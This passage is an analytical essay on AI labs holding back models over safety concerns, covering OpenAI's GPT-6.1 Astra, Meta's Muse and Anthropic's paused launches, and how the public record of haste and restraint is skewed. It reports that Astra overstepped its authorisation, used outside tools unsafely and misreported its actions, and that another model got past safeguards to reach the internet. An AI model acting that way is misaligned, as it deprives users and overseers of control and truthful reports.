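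In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it told users what it had done. It would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken.

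These two faults make each other worse. A user can correct an agent that oversteps its instructions if the agent reports what it did. If the report is false, she may not find out until the damage appears somewhere else.

Jain also described a trade-off with what OpenAI calls "laziness", a model's tendency to stop and ask permission at every obstacle, which makes it tiresome to use. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so the fault that kept it off the market was closely related to something customers would have liked. A company more worried about its launch could have advertised the model as unusually persistent.

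OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what safety standard the model had to meet. Jain told the Wall Street Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The Wall Street Journal did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal a sudden decline, but is less likely to reveal that the standard was too low to begin with, since a model slightly better than a bad predecessor would pass. Vaughan's account of Challenger is a warning against judging each decision only by the one before it.

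It is also unclear who made the decision. Jain explained it but did not claim to have made it, and the announcements attribute it to the company. Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI's written rules give the final decision on a release to the chief executive or someone he designates. The public does not know whether the safety advisers recommended against this release, whether anyone argued for going ahead, or how close the decision was.

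In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomes the decision but says that outsiders need a way to find out how it was made, and that such choices shouldn't depend only on a voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, finds it odd to debate the matter at all, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes failed. He adds that the information released so far isn't enough to judge how likely this model was to do harm.

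The decision probably lost OpenAI some sales and deprived it of an obvious product to show at its conference. But GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for less than a month, so customers already had a strong new model. A release was also unusually risky for the company itself. It had just paused training of its most advanced models because one had got through new safeguards and reached the internet, and its president was due at the White House on the day of the conference. Another incident that autumn would have been very damaging. OpenAI may have acted purely out of concern for safety, but a company that cared only about money might have made the same decision.

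Associated Press calls the decision a delay, while Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* calls it a cancellation. Both are partly right, because OpenAI will drop this version but build later ones on the same base model. It plans to look for the root cause and then reward the right behaviour in further training. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault may leave the fault in place, and asks for evidence that the improvement holds elsewhere. If the next version passes those two evaluations, OpenAI will need new ones to find out why it passed.

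### Delays at Meta and Anthropic

Meta has also said that it held back a model. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay of Meta's Muse model in September to support his suggestion that the industry didn't need to slow down together. The delay supports this only if companies can be relied on to hold back models over safety concerns when nobody makes them.

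Anthropic went further on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as well as delaying the training of its next model. Amodei called the delayed launches costly. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that some were postponed because the safeguards against misuse were not strong enough. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

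The postponed launches are more relevant evidence here than the delayed start of training. A company that delays training loses time, but it has no finished product to sell and no customers expecting one soon. Anthropic also had few tests to ignore for a model it had not begun to train. To postpone a finished model, somebody has to recognize that its safeguards are inadequate and decide not to sell it yet. Scripps News doesn't name the postponed models or give their original launch dates, so outsiders can't tell how close to launch they were.

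According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that Anthropic delayed training mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, not because of a security incident or a credible fear of one. If that is right, the delay differs from OpenAI's August pauses, which followed a breach. Anthropic delayed even though it had dropped its promise to pause nine months earlier, but without such a promise, customers can't count on it to do so again.

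Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei published his essay. Other news may have moved the price, and one day is a short test, but the rise is some evidence that shareholders will not always force a listed company to hurry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom that makes the risks of AI more acute. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its choices in ways that are hard to see from outside.

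### What the public record leaves out

The cases are few, and different kinds of people disclosed them.

| Event | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o tested in a week, May 2024 | Anonymous accounts, partly conceded by the company |
| Testing times cut at OpenAI, April 2025 | Anonymous accounts |
| Opus 4.6 evaluation work under time pressure, early 2026 | Company statement |
| Warnings about monitoring at OpenAI, 2026 | Emails seen by reporters, and anonymous accounts |
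| OpenAI's pauses and the slower release of Astra, August 2026 | Company statements |
| Delay of Meta's Muse, 2026 | Company statement |
| GPT-6.1 Astra not released, September 2026 | Company statement, and an interview with a named official |
| Anthropic's postponed launches and training delay, November 2026 | Company statements |

All but one of the reports of haste come from people who were not supposed to talk, while all the reports of restraint come from the companies, so counting the reports can be misleading. Suppose companies rush ten releases in a year and delay ten others. If employees leak one in five of the rushed releases and companies announce nine in ten of the delays, the public would hear of two rushed releases and nine delays, and might conclude that the industry was very careful.

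The public record can also be biased against AI companies. A company may drop a doubtful model months before anyone outside has heard of it, and a well-run test that finishes on schedule is not news. Employees with complaints are more likely to call a reporter than those who thought they had enough time. Chan, who wrote a recent paper with senior researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, nevertheless told Gioino and other reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models".

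Even a complete list would not show what effect the deadlines had. Nobody knows what a second week of testing would have found in GPT-4o, which had one, or what would have happened if OpenAI had launched Astra on the original date instead of taking longer. The drug studies could compare hundreds of approvals, whereas this evidence covers a handful of models from a few companies, which differ in their abilities, their safeguards and the attention they received.

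A developer could estimate how a deadline affects testing by having some testers continue after the launch as if there had been no launch date, without showing them reports from users. This only approximates a direct comparison, because the same model can't be released both with and without a deadline. Suppose Larkfield's testers had found six serious faults by Thursday and four more in the next two months. Because of the launch date, the director would have signed without knowing about at least four of the ten.
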